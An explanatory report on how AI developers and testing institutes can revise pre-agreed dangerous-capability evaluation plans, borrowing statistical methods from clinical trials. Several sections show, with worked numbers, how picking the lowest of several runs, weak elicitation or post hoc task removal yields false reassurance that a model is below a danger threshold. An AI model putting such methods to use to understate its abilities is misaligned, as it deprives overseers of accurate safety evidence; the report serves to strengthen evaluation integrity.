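# Adaptive designs and change control for revising agreed evaluation plans

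## What is an agreed evaluation plan, and what goes wrong when it changes?

In AI safety testing, an evaluation plan is a document in which a model's developer and an outside testing institute agree which tests to run, how to run them, and what the developer must do if the results are bad. Ideally they agree on it before the model is finished. The tests measure whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network with little human help. The testing institute may be a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), or a non-profit, such as METR. Much of the thinking about how to write such a plan, and how to change it later without cheating, comes from medicine, where the sponsor of a drug trial writes a protocol before the first patient takes the drug.

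A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the form goes back to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that early safety cases for AI may rely on tests showing that a model lacks some dangerous ability. Reviewers want those tests agreed before results exist, because a developer who has seen the results can pick the tests that support the argument.

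Developers have an incentive to report evaluation results selectively. In *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for planning AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues explain that a commercial developer can make its own system look better by reporting only the benchmarks on which it does well, comparing it with rivals only where it comes out ahead, and choosing the most favorable metric. They liken this to the drug industry, where companies often hid or played down evidence that a drug failed or had side effects, until most countries made sponsors register their methods and analysis plans in advance.

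### The parts of a plan

An agreed evaluation plan needs to set out how a test will be run, what its results would mean and what decision follows from each result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, covers the first of these in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide defines an evaluation protocol as the full set of procedures that evaluators carry out: which test items they include, how they format prompts, how they query the model and how they score its answers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) address the second in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They want developers to state which threat each test bears on and which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability, and they want thresholds set before anyone runs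 the test.

Trial protocols have most of the same parts under other names. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that every protocol for a randomised trial should cover, from objectives and eligibility to sample size and rules for stopping early. The table compares the two kinds of document, with a small hypothetical plan in the middle column.

| Part of an evaluation plan | In the hypothetical plan | Nearest part of a trial protocol |
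|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model that can break into computer networks with little human help | Indication: the disease and the patients that the drug is for |
| Tasks | 200 cyber tasks | Sample size |
| Elicitation (whatever brings out the most a model can do) | One attempt per task, on a fixed computing budget | Dose and schedule |
| Harness (the software that presents tasks, supplies tools and collects answers) | Harness A, in a named version | Trial procedures and instruments |
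| Scoring | Share of the tasks solved | Endpoint: the outcome that the trial measures |
| Threshold | 20% solved | Success criterion |
| Decision | Above 20%, the developer adds extra safeguards before release | None: a regulator decides after the trial |

The match is loose in places (a task is not much like a patient), and a drug sponsor hopes for a big effect, while a model's developer hopes for a low score on a danger test. In a drug trial, statisticians start from the null hypothesis that the drug does nothing. A Type I error, which means rejecting a true null hypothesis, can put a useless drug on the market. In a danger test, the cautious null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, so a Type I error is *false reassurance*: concluding that a model is below a danger threshold when it is not.

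Because of this reversal, a developer who prompts a model carelessly, or gives it poor tools, lowers the score and helps its own case, whereas a sponsor who measures blood pressure carelessly will usually make the drug's effect harder to detect and hurt its case. A plan that fixes the tasks and the threshold but specifies little about elicitation therefore lets the developer benefit from careless work.

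Real evaluation plans leave some details open. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes what the institute writes down before it gets access to a model: the risk background, tasks, baselines, scoring, elicitation guidelines, and the headline claims that the final report might make. The plan omits the final prompts and settings because evaluators can tune them only once they have access to the model. To keep this tuning from inflating the score, AISI tunes on one set of tasks and tests on another. At the time, deciding in advance which results would count as over a threshold was still a goal.

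### Three kinds of change

The most important facts about a change are whether the written plan already described it and whether the people making it knew the results.

An *adaptation* is a change whose trigger and form were specified in the plan before testing began. The hypothetical plan could contain a rule that if the score lands between 17% and 23%, the testing institute runs another 200 tasks and pools the answers. Everyone will know the first score by then, but this does little harm because the rule leaves little to decide. The pooled analysis still has to allow for the extra look at the data. AISI has piloted something similar with tiers of testing, in which a worrying result from quick automated tests triggers slower manual work. Trial regulators make the same distinction. The draft international guideline in the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) covers only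 changes that the sponsor specified before the trial began.

An *amendment* is a change that the plan did not foresee, and it matters whether the people making it already know the results. Suppose someone has posted the solutions to 12 of the 200 tasks on a public website, and the model may have been trained on them. If the institute discovers this two months before testing and swaps in 12 fresh tasks, it has made an amendment without knowledge of results. The new tasks might turn out easier or harder than the old ones, but nobody could have chosen them to steer the outcome.

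Suppose instead that the developer discovers the leak after the test. The model has solved 44 tasks, or 22%, so the safeguards apply. The developer then looks for flaws, finds the leaked solutions, and asks to drop the 12 affected tasks. The model had solved 10 of them, so without them its score is 34 out of 188, about 18%, and the safeguards no longer apply. This is an amendment made with knowledge of the results. The developer is right that leaked tasks inflate scores, but perhaps nobody would have searched for leaks if the model had scored 18% the first time. Perhaps nobody searched for flaws that lower scores either, such as a broken answer checker that marked correct solutions wrong.

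*Post hoc rationalisation* means changing a test, or its interpretation, because of the result and then giving another reason. That reason may be true without being the motive, so checking it on its merits does not show whether the result prompted the change. A checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has reviewers look for commitments on scope and task selection made beforehand, "rather than retrofitting explanations after results". When a real flaw surfaces late, one remedy is to leave the old plan visible. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) commits to issuing a new, flagged version and keeping the original as the record for the experiments run under it.

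How much people knew about the results when they changed a plan is usually a matter of degree. In the FDA's *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonized Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026), a standard template for trial protocols, sponsors state roughly what share of participants had enrolled when they approved an amendment. This is a fair gauge of how much data existed, although in a blinded trial the sponsor may have seen none of it broken down by treatment. AI developers are not blinded in this way and can test the model throughout training. AISI asks them for their internal test results so that it can calibrate its own tests, so the outside testers may also have a fair idea of what results to expect.

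*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of how one-off audits miss the damage that AI agents do, shows what a partial blindfold looks like. The researchers tuned their method on four models, then committed themselves to a written plan before they contacted any of the three models reserved for the real test. A second version of the plan closed five choices that the first had left open, among them how few cases would suffice for computing a miss rate. The log implies that this revision too came before the reserved models ran. If so, it was an amendment without knowledge of the results that counted, made by people who knew plenty of other results. (They also named a spare model in advance, in case one of the reserved ones proved unusable. That is an adaptation.)

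### What free choice does to a threshold

The hypothetical plan makes it possible to put a number on the harm. Let the model's true rate be 22%: given an endless supply of such tasks, it would solve 22 in every hundred, so the safeguards ought to apply. Treat each of the 200 tasks as an independent draw with a 22% chance of success. The score from one run then scatters around 22% with a standard deviation of

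$$\sqrt{\frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{200}} \approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 percentage points. The threshold lies 2 points below the true rate, about 0.68 standard deviations, and a normal distribution puts about 25% of its mass below that point. One honest run gives false reassurance a quarter of the time.

(Counting whole tasks gives 22% or 28%, depending on whether exactly 40 solved tasks counts as over the line. The plan should settle that too.)

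Next, let the developer run five versions of the test and report the lowest score. The versions might differ in the wording of the prompt, the list of tools, or the choice of 200 tasks from a larger pool. Assume that they are equally hard, so that the true rate is 22% on each, and that their scores are independent. The lowest score falls below the threshold unless all five come out above it:

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76.$$

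The chance of false reassurance has risen from one in four to three in four, even though the model is the same and every number in the report is correct. Just two versions would raise it to 43%.

Five runs contain more information than one, so the harm comes from selecting which result to report. A developer who reported the average of the five would get a figure below 20% only about 6% of the time. Reporting the highest would reduce false reassurance to about 0.1%, but a model whose true rate is 18%, which should pass, would then fail nearly three times in four.

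The estimate assumes that the five scores are independent and that the versions are equally difficult. The first assumption can overstate the chance that the lowest score is reassuring. If all five versions use the same 200 tasks, their scores will tend to rise and fall together, and the chance lies somewhere between 25% and 76%. The second assumption can understate it, because some prompts and tools are worse than others. A developer free to choose can settle on a version with a true rate of 15% and get a reassuring score with little help from luck. Luck alone hides only models near the threshold. For a model with a true rate of 25%, one run gives false reassurance about 5% of the time and the lowest of five about 23%. For a model at 30%, both figures are below 1%.

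Five is not a large number, either. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), a study of how much such choices can distort a result, tested each of 14 models in 11 configurations. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies that tested several variants of a model to fit particular benchmarks. Those companies wanted high scores on tests of general ability, and McCaslin and colleagues raise only the possibility of similar conduct in safety testing.

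This could happen even with an honest developer. An engineer sees a score of 22%, notices that the harness gave the model a tool most attackers would lack, and removes it. The second run scores 21%. A colleague reasonably objects that the prompt gave away too much, so they revise it. The model scores 19% on the third run, and they stop there because nobody thinks of a reason to test again.

### When nobody changes the plan

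Forbidding all changes, though a natural response, can make an evaluation understate what attackers could do with the model. Suppose the developer and the institute forbid changes, and someone outside publishes a better harness in the months between agreement and testing. The model solves 15% of such tasks with harness A but would solve 35% with the new harness, which attackers will use. The institute follows the plan exactly, runs harness A once, and reports the result.

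The score falls below 20% about 98% of the time. This is a higher rate of false reassurance than the developer got by picking the lowest of five, even though everyone has acted properly. Using 2,000 tasks instead of 200 would make the wrong answer almost certain under harness A, because the larger sample would measure more precisely something that no longer matters. In an honest run on the model with a true rate of 22%, the larger sample would reduce the effect of luck, and the result would mislead less than 2% of the time.

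It is normal for plans to go out of date in this way. AISI's list of events that should prompt new testing includes outsiders developing new agent frameworks or new ways of drawing out a model's abilities. A fixed computing budget also goes out of date. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

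Outdated tasks can also set off alarms that are false, or at least uninformative. If every new model solves 95% of the 200 tasks, all of them cross the threshold, and every developer has a respectable argument for ignoring the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a benchmark saturated once it no longer distinguishes between high-scoring models. The plan also covers only one hazard. If training unexpectedly produced a model that was good at manipulating people, no score on 200 cyber tasks would reveal it.

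## How can a study act on early results without raising its error rate?

Suppose the sponsor of a drug trial plans to enrol 500 patients but wants an answer sooner. After every 100 patients, a statistician compares the drug with a placebo, and the sponsor will stop the trial at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level. Each of the first four comparisons is an *interim analysis*, meaning one done before all the study's data are in. If the drug does nothing, each comparison has a 5% chance of being significant, and the chance that at least one of the five is significant is about 14%.

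In 1969, Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated the chance that a trial of a useless drug would produce a false positive if the data were tested at the 5% level at every look. The chance is 8.3% with two equally spaced looks and 19.3% with ten, and it approaches 100% if the looks continue indefinitely. Five looks at one trial are less likely to produce a false positive than five separate trials, for which the chance is about 23%, because each look reuses the patients from the one before and so tends to agree with it.

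### Group sequential designs

The standard method is to require stronger evidence at each look. In a *group sequential design*, the sponsor fixes the maximum number of patients and the times of the looks before the trial starts. At each look, the statistician uses all the data so far to compute a z-score, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If the z-score is beyond the boundary for that look, the trial can stop and the sponsor can claim an effect. Otherwise the trial continues to the next look, and at the last look the drug succeeds or fails.

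The boundaries have to account for the overlap between looks. Let $t_k$ be the share of the planned information available at look $k$, which in a simple trial is the share of patients with results. If the drug does nothing, each $z_k$ has a standard normal distribution, and the correlation between an earlier look $j$ and a later look $k$ is $\sqrt{t_j/t_k}$. The statistician then needs boundaries $c_1,\dots,c_K$ such that

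$$P\left(|z_k|\ge c_k \text{ for at least one } k\right)=\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the Type I error that the trial may have in total. Many sets of boundaries satisfy this. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 to use the same boundary at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 to start very strict and relax, with $c_k = C/\sqrt{t_k}$. For five looks and a total error of 5%, Pocock's constant is 2.413 and $C$ is 2.040.

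| Look | Share of patients | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Total Type I error | | 14.2% | 5% | 5% |

A useless drug would reach the first O'Brien-Fleming boundary in about one in 200,000 trials, so trials hardly ever stop at the first look. Pocock's boundary makes early stopping much easier but requires stronger evidence at the end. A trial that finishes with a z-score of 2.2 fails under Pocock's boundary, though it would have succeeded without interim looks. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a sponsor who uses Pocock's boundaries must be ready to enrol about 21% more patients than in a trial without interim looks, compared with about 3% more with O'Brien-Fleming.

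Both methods assume that everyone knows the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Real committees meet when their members are free. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this by treating the permitted error as a budget, a practice now called *alpha spending*. The sponsor fixes a function that gives the total error spent by the time a share $t$ of the information is in, and the statistician computes each boundary when the look takes place. Two common choices imitate the older boundaries. For a one-sided test they are

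$$\alpha_{\mathrm{OF}}(t)=2\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha_{\mathrm{P}}(t)=\alpha\,\ln\bigl(1+(e-1)t\bigr).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$.

For example, a one-sided test at 0.025, the usual level when only a benefit counts as success, might have one interim look at half the information. For the O'Brien-Fleming type, $z_{0.0125}$ is 2.241, and dividing by $\sqrt{0.5}$ gives 3.170. A normal variable exceeds that with probability 0.00076. The look spends twice that probability, about 0.0015, so its boundary is 2.96. The Pocock type spends $0.025\times\ln(1.859)\approx 0.0155$, with a boundary of 2.16. The remaining error sets the final boundary, which is 1.97 for the O'Brien-Fleming type and 2.20 for the Pocock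 type. Without an interim look it would be 1.96, so a single O'Brien-Fleming look barely raises the final boundary.

The committee may move an interim look for scheduling reasons, but it cannot bring the next look forward because the last z-score nearly crossed the boundary. The error-rate calculation assumes that the timing of looks does not depend on the results.

Even when the error rate is controlled, trials that stop early overestimate the effect on average, because they stop when their data happen to be extreme. The E20 draft that the FDA published recommends estimates and confidence intervals that correct for this. It also recommends reporting two analyses, one of the data at stopping and one that includes the results that arrived afterwards. Stopping early also leaves less evidence about side effects, which is sometimes reason enough not to look at the results early.

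### Stopping a trial that is going badly

A sponsor may also want to stop a trial when the drug is unlikely to succeed, which statisticians call stopping for *futility*. This does not raise the Type I error rate and may lower it, because if a trial of an ineffective drug stops halfway, it cannot go on to produce a false positive by chance in the second half.

Suppose the plan requires the trial to stop at half the information if the z-score is below 1. This removes about 0.0048 of the 0.025 chance that a useless drug succeeds at the end, so the sponsor could lower the final boundary from 1.96 to about 1.85 and still keep the Type I error rate within 2.5%. The rule is then *binding*, meaning the error rate stays within that limit only if the trial follows the rule. If the committee sees a z-score of 0.9 and continues anyway, perhaps because the drug seems to help with a different symptom,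 the Type I error rate rises to about 3.2%.

Under a *non-binding* futility rule, the sponsor leaves the final boundary at 1.96, as if the rule did not exist, and the committee can overrule it without raising the error rate. The E20 draft generally recommends this because a decision to give up on a drug rarely follows a formula and may depend on safety or other outcomes. I think the numbers alone support that advice, since a binding rule lowers the boundary only slightly and the committee may never overrule it.

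### Changing the design halfway

The simplest response to an early result is to stop the trial. If the drug seems to work but less well than expected, a sponsor may instead want to enlarge the trial. Because the final sample size then depends on the interim result, the ordinary analysis no longer controls the Type I error rate, which can more than double, according to the E20 draft.

A *combination test* avoids this by keeping the two stages apart. The statistician computes $Z_1$ from the first stage's patients alone and $Z_2$ from the second stage's patients alone, and adds them with weights that the plan fixed in advance:

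$$Z=w_1Z_1+w_2Z_2,\qquad w_1^2+w_2^2=1.$$

If the drug has no effect, $Z_2$ is standard normal whatever the size of the second stage, so $Z$ is too. The sponsor can therefore choose that size after seeing $Z_1$, and can even depart from its own rule for doing so.

Some statisticians dislike this because it can give equally informative patients unequal weight. Suppose the plan called for 100 patients in each stage and gave the stages equal weight, but the sponsor then enrols 300 in the second. Each second-stage patient now counts only about 58% as much as a first-stage patient. Weighting all patients equally after the fact would inflate the error rate again.

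The *conditional error principle*, which Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer set out in 2001, goes further and permits a redesign that nobody foresaw. Before the change, the statistician calculates the probability, given the data so far, that the original plan would declare success if the drug had no effect. The sponsor may then replace the rest of the trial with any new test of the same hypothesis whose chance of a false positive is no higher than that probability.

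Suppose that the plan had a single final test at 0.025 and that the z-score at half the information is 1.2. The final z-score will be $\sqrt{0.5}\times 1.2$ plus $\sqrt{0.5}$ times the z-score of the second half, and it has to reach 1.96. The chance of that under the null hypothesis is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{1.96-\sqrt{0.5}\times 1.2}{\sqrt{0.5}}\right)=1-\Phi(1.57)\approx 0.058.$$

The sponsor may therefore test the redesigned remainder, on new patients only, at a level of about 0.058. This is higher than 0.025 because the drug did well in the first half. At a halfway z-score of 0 the permitted level would be 0.003, and at 2 it would be 0.22. If the drug has no effect, these levels average exactly 0.025 over all possible first-half results, so the redesign does not raise the trial's error rate.

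Poor early results still count against a trial after it is redesigned, so a sponsor who redesigns it out of disappointment has no better chance of a false success than one who does so for a good scientific reason. This guarantee requires an original plan precise enough to calculate how much error remained at the time of the change, which is impossible if the plan left the final test open.

### Tests that permit a look at any time

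The methods so far need a planned sample size, or at least a planned amount of information, but *anytime-valid* tests need neither. Many of them use an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the fortune of a bettor who starts with one unit and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if it were true. A large fortune is evidence that the hypothesis is false. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, under the null hypothesis, the chance that the fortune ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often the tester looks.

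Suppose the hypothetical evaluation plan uses the cautious null hypothesis that the model would solve at least 20% of such tasks. The tester bets on a true rate of 10%. Each solved task multiplies the fortune by $0.10/0.20=0.5$, and each failed task multiplies it by $0.90/0.80=1.125$. At a true rate of exactly 20%, the average multiplier is $0.2\times 0.5+0.8\times 1.125=1$, and at higher rates it is lower. To keep the chance of false reassurance at 2.5% or less, the tester waits until the fortune reaches 40 before rejecting the null hypothesis.

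Thirty-two failures in a row would be enough to pass. A model with a true success rate of 10% passes after about 100 tasks on average. But these bets slowly lose money on a model at 15%, which is also below the threshold, so it may never pass. A tester can choose more modest odds for such a model, but will then need more tasks. Anytime-valid tests generally need more data than a group sequential design that fits the actual schedule of looks, so they are most useful when nobody can predict that schedule.

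Sequential tests have some early uses with language models. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of a changed model with those of its original, and could detect meaningful shifts in toxicity and translation quality from hundreds of examples. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential tests to the steps of an AI agent's run to flag runs likely to fail while limiting false alarms. Both look for changes or failures in a system's behaviour. Certifying that a model is below a danger threshold is a different use, but the same mathematics applies.

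### What drug regulators count as an adaptation

E20 is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry write common guidelines. The draft defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on an interim analysis of data from the trial's own participants. Besides early stopping, it covers changes to the sample size, the patient population, the treatments under study and each patient's chance of receiving each treatment.

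E20 does not cover unplanned changes, even when an independent committee proposes them after an unexpected interim result. It also excludes changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. An unforeseen redesign may therefore preserve the error rate through the conditional error principle and still not count as an adaptation under E20.

E20's scope matters for AI because many reasons to change an evaluation plan come from outside the study. E20 would not cover an adaptation such as "if someone publishes a better harness, use it", because the trigger is not a result of the study. No spending function can be used to calculate how much of the allowed error rate such a change uses up.

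For changes within its scope, the FDA's draft asks sponsors to justify the need to adapt in a confirmatory trial and to keep the number and complexity of the changes low. Sponsors should also write down the rule they expect to follow and say in advance whether the analysis depends on following it strictly. Where no formula gives the error rate, they should simulate the trial, perhaps 100,000 times or more for each scenario. Simulations still leave some doubt, because nobody can simulate every set of conditions under which a drug might have no effect.

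Industry groups praised the draft guideline overall but objected that an adaptive design seems to need more justification than a conventional one, as Eglovitch reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026). Requiring more is defensible if each added choice makes a trial harder to interpret. It is harder to defend for a single interim look with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, since even according to the draft, a carefully planned look may add very little uncertainty.

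ICH endorsed the draft of E20 on 25 June 2025, and the FDA issued it for comment that September. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) lists only one final guideline from the June 2026 assembly, an annex on good clinical practice. At its November 2026 meeting, the assembly adopted a guideline on drug stability in storage, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*. There is no sign that either meeting finalised E20, so it is safest to treat it as a draft, which does not replace the guidance in force in each region.

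### Do the methods carry over to AI?

The same arithmetic applies if the null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the threshold. In the hypothetical plan, a score just under 20% is then no longer enough to avoid the safeguards. With 200 tasks and a permitted false reassurance rate of 2.5%, the model must solve 28 or fewer (14%) to avoid them. A model with a true rate of 22% would do so less than 1% of the time, compared with a quarter of the time under the old rule.

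This also means that safe models can fail. A safe model with a true rate of 15% passes only about two times in five. With 1,000 tasks it would almost always pass, so the developer now has a reason to want a larger test.

The institute can easily add an interim look after 100 tasks. With O'Brien-Fleming-type spending, it can pass the model at once if the model has solved 8 or fewer, and the final limit stays at 28. With Pocock-type spending, the interim limit is 11 and the final limit is 27. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass at the halfway point about 32% of the time under the O'Brien-Fleming type and 70% under the Pocock type.

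In this setting, a futility rule serves as a safety rule. If the model solves 40 of the first 100 tasks, the institute can stop the study and require the safeguards. Stopping early in this way can add false alarms but cannot increase false reassurance. The institute should still keep the rule non-binding, so that a developer cannot use it to argue for a more lenient final limit.

How much an interim look saves depends on the test. The E20 draft notes that adaptive designs may offer little when patients enrol quickly compared with the time it takes to measure their outcomes. The same is often true of automated evaluations, since a testing institute can run all 200 tasks in parallel. Interim looks are more useful when experts attack a model by hand over several weeks, or when volunteers attempt laboratory work with the model's help. The institute should put the tasks in random order, because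 if the hardest ones come first, the early score will be too low and falsely reassuring.

Checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, are a worse fit. A trial tests the same drug throughout, but two checkpoints are different models, so their results can't be added together as evidence about either one. Suppose the institute tests an early checkpoint with a true rate of 10% on 100 tasks, tests the final model with a true rate of 25% on another 100, and pools the results. The pooled score would fall within the limit of 28 about 11% of the time. If the final model had been tested on all 200 tasks, its score would have fallen within the limit well under 0.1% of the time.

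The developer can also get more chances to pass by testing several checkpoints. If it tests five that are each exactly at the threshold, using fresh tasks for each, and releases one that passes, the chance of at least one false pass is about 12%. The institute could divide the 2.5% error rate among the five tests. A simpler plan is to use the early results only to design the test, and to base the decision on a full test of the model that the developer will release.

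A change of harness causes a similar problem for the conditional error principle, which requires both halves of the study to test the same hypothesis. Suppose the model solves about 15 of the first 100 tasks with harness A, a z-score of roughly 1.2 in the reassuring direction. The institute then learns of a much better harness and uses it for the rest. By the calculation above, it could test the remainder at 0.058. But the low score may be due to harness A, in which case it does not justify the more lenient threshold. "The model is dangerous with harness A" is a different hypothesis from "the model is dangerous with the best harness available", so the institute should start again at 0.025 with the new harness and leave out the earlier answers.

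Even a perfect sequential test supports conclusions only about the kind of task it includes. Trial patients are not a random sample of all future patients, but they do have the disease being treated. Evaluators choose cyber tasks that are feasible to build and score, and nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample 200 from at random. A false reassurance rate of 2.5% therefore applies only to conclusions about the model's success rate on similar tasks. The chance of being wrong about real attacks could be much higher, and no stopping boundary accounts for that.

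Treating similar tasks as independent also raises the error rate. Suppose the 200 tasks come in 20 families of ten, such as ten variations on the same software flaw, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the score is then $1+9\times 0.3=3.7$ times what independent tasks would give, so the 200 tasks carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. A test designed for a 2.5% rate of false reassurance, assuming independent tasks, would have a rate of about 15%, slightly more than the error from five uncorrected looks. An institute can correct for this by analysing whole families as units, if the plan specifies which tasks belong together.

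## How do platform trials add and drop arms under one protocol?

The methods so far compare one treatment with one control. If a promising new drug appears three years into an ordinary trial, it needs its own trial, with a new protocol, new hospitals and another placebo group. A *platform trial* can add the drug as a new *arm*, a group of participants assigned the same treatment, because arms enter and leave under one lasting protocol.

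Platform trials are one use of a *master protocol*. The FDA's revised draft guidance, *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), defines a master protocol as a protocol with several substudies. Each substudy evaluates one drug in one disease or disease subtype. An *umbrella trial* tests several drugs in one disease, and a *basket trial* tests one drug in several diseases. A platform trial can do either or both, and it has no fixed list of drugs.

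Testing several drugs against a shared control group takes far fewer patients than running separate trials. In an example from the FDA, a trial has 600 patients, four drugs and one control group. Its comparisons of each drug with the control are most precise with 200 patients in the control group and 100 on each drug. Four separate trials would need about 1,070 patients in total to match that precision.

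REMAP-CAP, an international trial in patients with severe pneumonia, divides its protocol into a core and several appendices. The core covers what all the treatments share, such as the main outcome, the committees and the general rules for reaching a conclusion. Each appendix covers one "domain", a set of competing treatments such as antibiotics or immune drugs, and specifies who may receive them and how. To add an immune drug, the investigators change the immune appendix and leave the antibiotic one alone. The core is relatively fixed, though they have issued several versions of it.

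If a flaw affects only one substudy, the FDA may halt that substudy and let the others continue, but a flaw in the overall protocol can halt the whole trial. In the EU, the first application should contain the master protocol and at least one sub-protocol, according to a talk by a statistician at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), who was giving his personal views (Framke, 2022, *Regulatory view on complex innovative designs*). He also encouraged sponsors to include a diagram of every closed, current and planned sub-protocol.

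### How arms came and went in three trials

STAMPEDE opened in Britain in 2005 with five research arms and a control arm, for men starting long-term hormone therapy for prostate cancer. At three planned interim analyses, the statisticians compared each research arm with the control on how long patients went without their cancer progressing. The required hazard ratio (the rate of progression or death relative to the control) became stricter at each analysis and was 0.92 at the second. Celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug given in two of the research arms, had a hazard ratio of 0.94 at that analysis. The data monitoring committee recommended that both arms stop recruiting, and the steering committee agreed. The investigators needed no new approval because the original design already contained the rule.

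Adding an arm took more work. To add the drug abiraterone, the investigators needed agreement from the funder, the manufacturer, the regulator and an ethics committee. They applied before the decision to stop the celecoxib arms, so the new arm was not a reaction to that result. Between 2011 and 2014 they randomised 960 men to abiraterone and 957 to the control. At the main analysis, 184 men in the abiraterone group and 262 in the control group had died. STAMPEDE later added four more arms, for ten in all.

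REMAP-CAP's stopping rules use probability thresholds. In its Covid-19 analyses, a treatment counted as effective once the statistical model gave more than a 99% probability that it was better than the control. It counted as futile at a 95% probability that any benefit was smaller than a set margin. A data monitoring committee reviewed the results against these thresholds. The trial's immune domain for Covid-19 eventually included four drugs and a control. One of the drugs, tocilizumab, reached the threshold for effectiveness in November 2020. In the published results, 28% of patients on tocilizumab died in hospital, compared with 36% in the control group.

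RECOVERY, a British trial in patients in hospital with Covid-19, relied more on judgement. Its data monitoring committee would alert the steering committee when the evidence on deaths was strong enough to change treatment worldwide. In June 2020 the investigators closed the hydroxychloroquine arm after the monitoring committee reviewed the data. Within 28 days, 27.0% of patients in that arm had died, compared with 25.0% on usual care. In the same month the steering committee, which had not seen the results, closed the dexamethasone arm because enough patients had enrolled. Dexamethasone turned out to reduce deaths from 25.7% to 22.9%. The trial eventually tested more than a dozen treatments.

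STAMPEDE and REMAP-CAP could drop an arm under a numerical rule written in advance. No trial had a formula for adding one, because nobody can predict which drugs will look promising years later. In this report's terms, dropping an arm can be an adaptation, while adding one is usually an amendment. The protocol can still set out in advance the procedure for adding an arm and the standard that the arm will have to meet.

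### Can a new arm use old control patients?

Suppose a platform trial enrols 200 control patients in its first year and 200 in its second. Drug C, which has no effect on deaths, joins at the start of the second year and also gets 200 patients. Hospital care improves between the two years, so the death rate on standard care falls from 30% to 24%.

| Group | Patients | Expected death rate |
|---|---|---|
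| Control, year 1 | 200 | 30% |
| Control, year 2 | 200 | 24% |
| Drug C, year 2 | 200 | 24% |
| All controls together | 400 | 27% |

Drug C correctly appears useless when compared with the second-year controls, who are its *concurrent* controls, but appears to cut the death rate by 3 percentage points when compared with all 400 controls. Using all 400 raises the chance of wrongly finding the drug effective in a one-sided test at the 2.5% level to about 12%. With 1,000 patients in each group instead of 200, the chance is about 43%, because the larger trial measures the improvement in hospital care more precisely, and that improvement is mistaken for an effect of the drug. If patients became sicker over time, the same mistake would hide the benefit of a drug that worked.

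Statisticians can try to remove the drift. Suppose drug A ran through both years and deaths on it fell from 25% to 19%. Assuming that time affects every arm equally, the statistician subtracts the same 6 points from the death rate among first-year controls and gets 24%, the right answer. But the correction is itself an estimate, so old controls add less information than new ones. In this example, the 200 first-year controls improve the estimate about as much as 67 extra second-year controls would.

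The assumption can also fail. If drug A became less effective in the second year, perhaps because the virus had changed, its death rate might fall only to 23%. The standard correction would then put the second-year control rate at 25%, and drug C would appear to have a 1-point benefit that does not exist.

Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2026) note in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* that using controls recruited before an arm opened may make a real effect easier to detect. This matters most in rare diseases, where a sponsor may struggle to find another 200 patients and few patients want a placebo. REMAP-CAP's main Covid-19 analyses drew on patients from different periods and adjusted for calendar time in two-week blocks. STAMPEDE, which studied a common disease and had years to recruit, compared abiraterone only with men who joined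 the control arm over the same period.

The FDA prefers concurrent controls who could have received the new drug. It allows exceptions in rare circumstances, but the sponsor must agree on them with the agency before the trial starts. Otherwise a sponsor could wait to see how the control group fares and then decide whether including earlier control patients would help. EMA's *Concept paper on platform trials* (2022) is more sceptical. It describes non-concurrent controls as a frequent feature of these trials that is "not needed by design" and may conflict with strict control of Type I error.

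For a common disease, the case for using old controls seems weak. Recruiting 67 more patients is inconvenient, but it requires no assumption about how time affects each arm.

### Should each arm have its own error rate?

If ten useless drugs are tested in separate trials, each with a 2.5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 22%. Drug regulators don't ask the ten sponsors to keep this combined chance to 2.5%. Some statisticians think the sponsors should have to if all ten drugs enter one platform trial.

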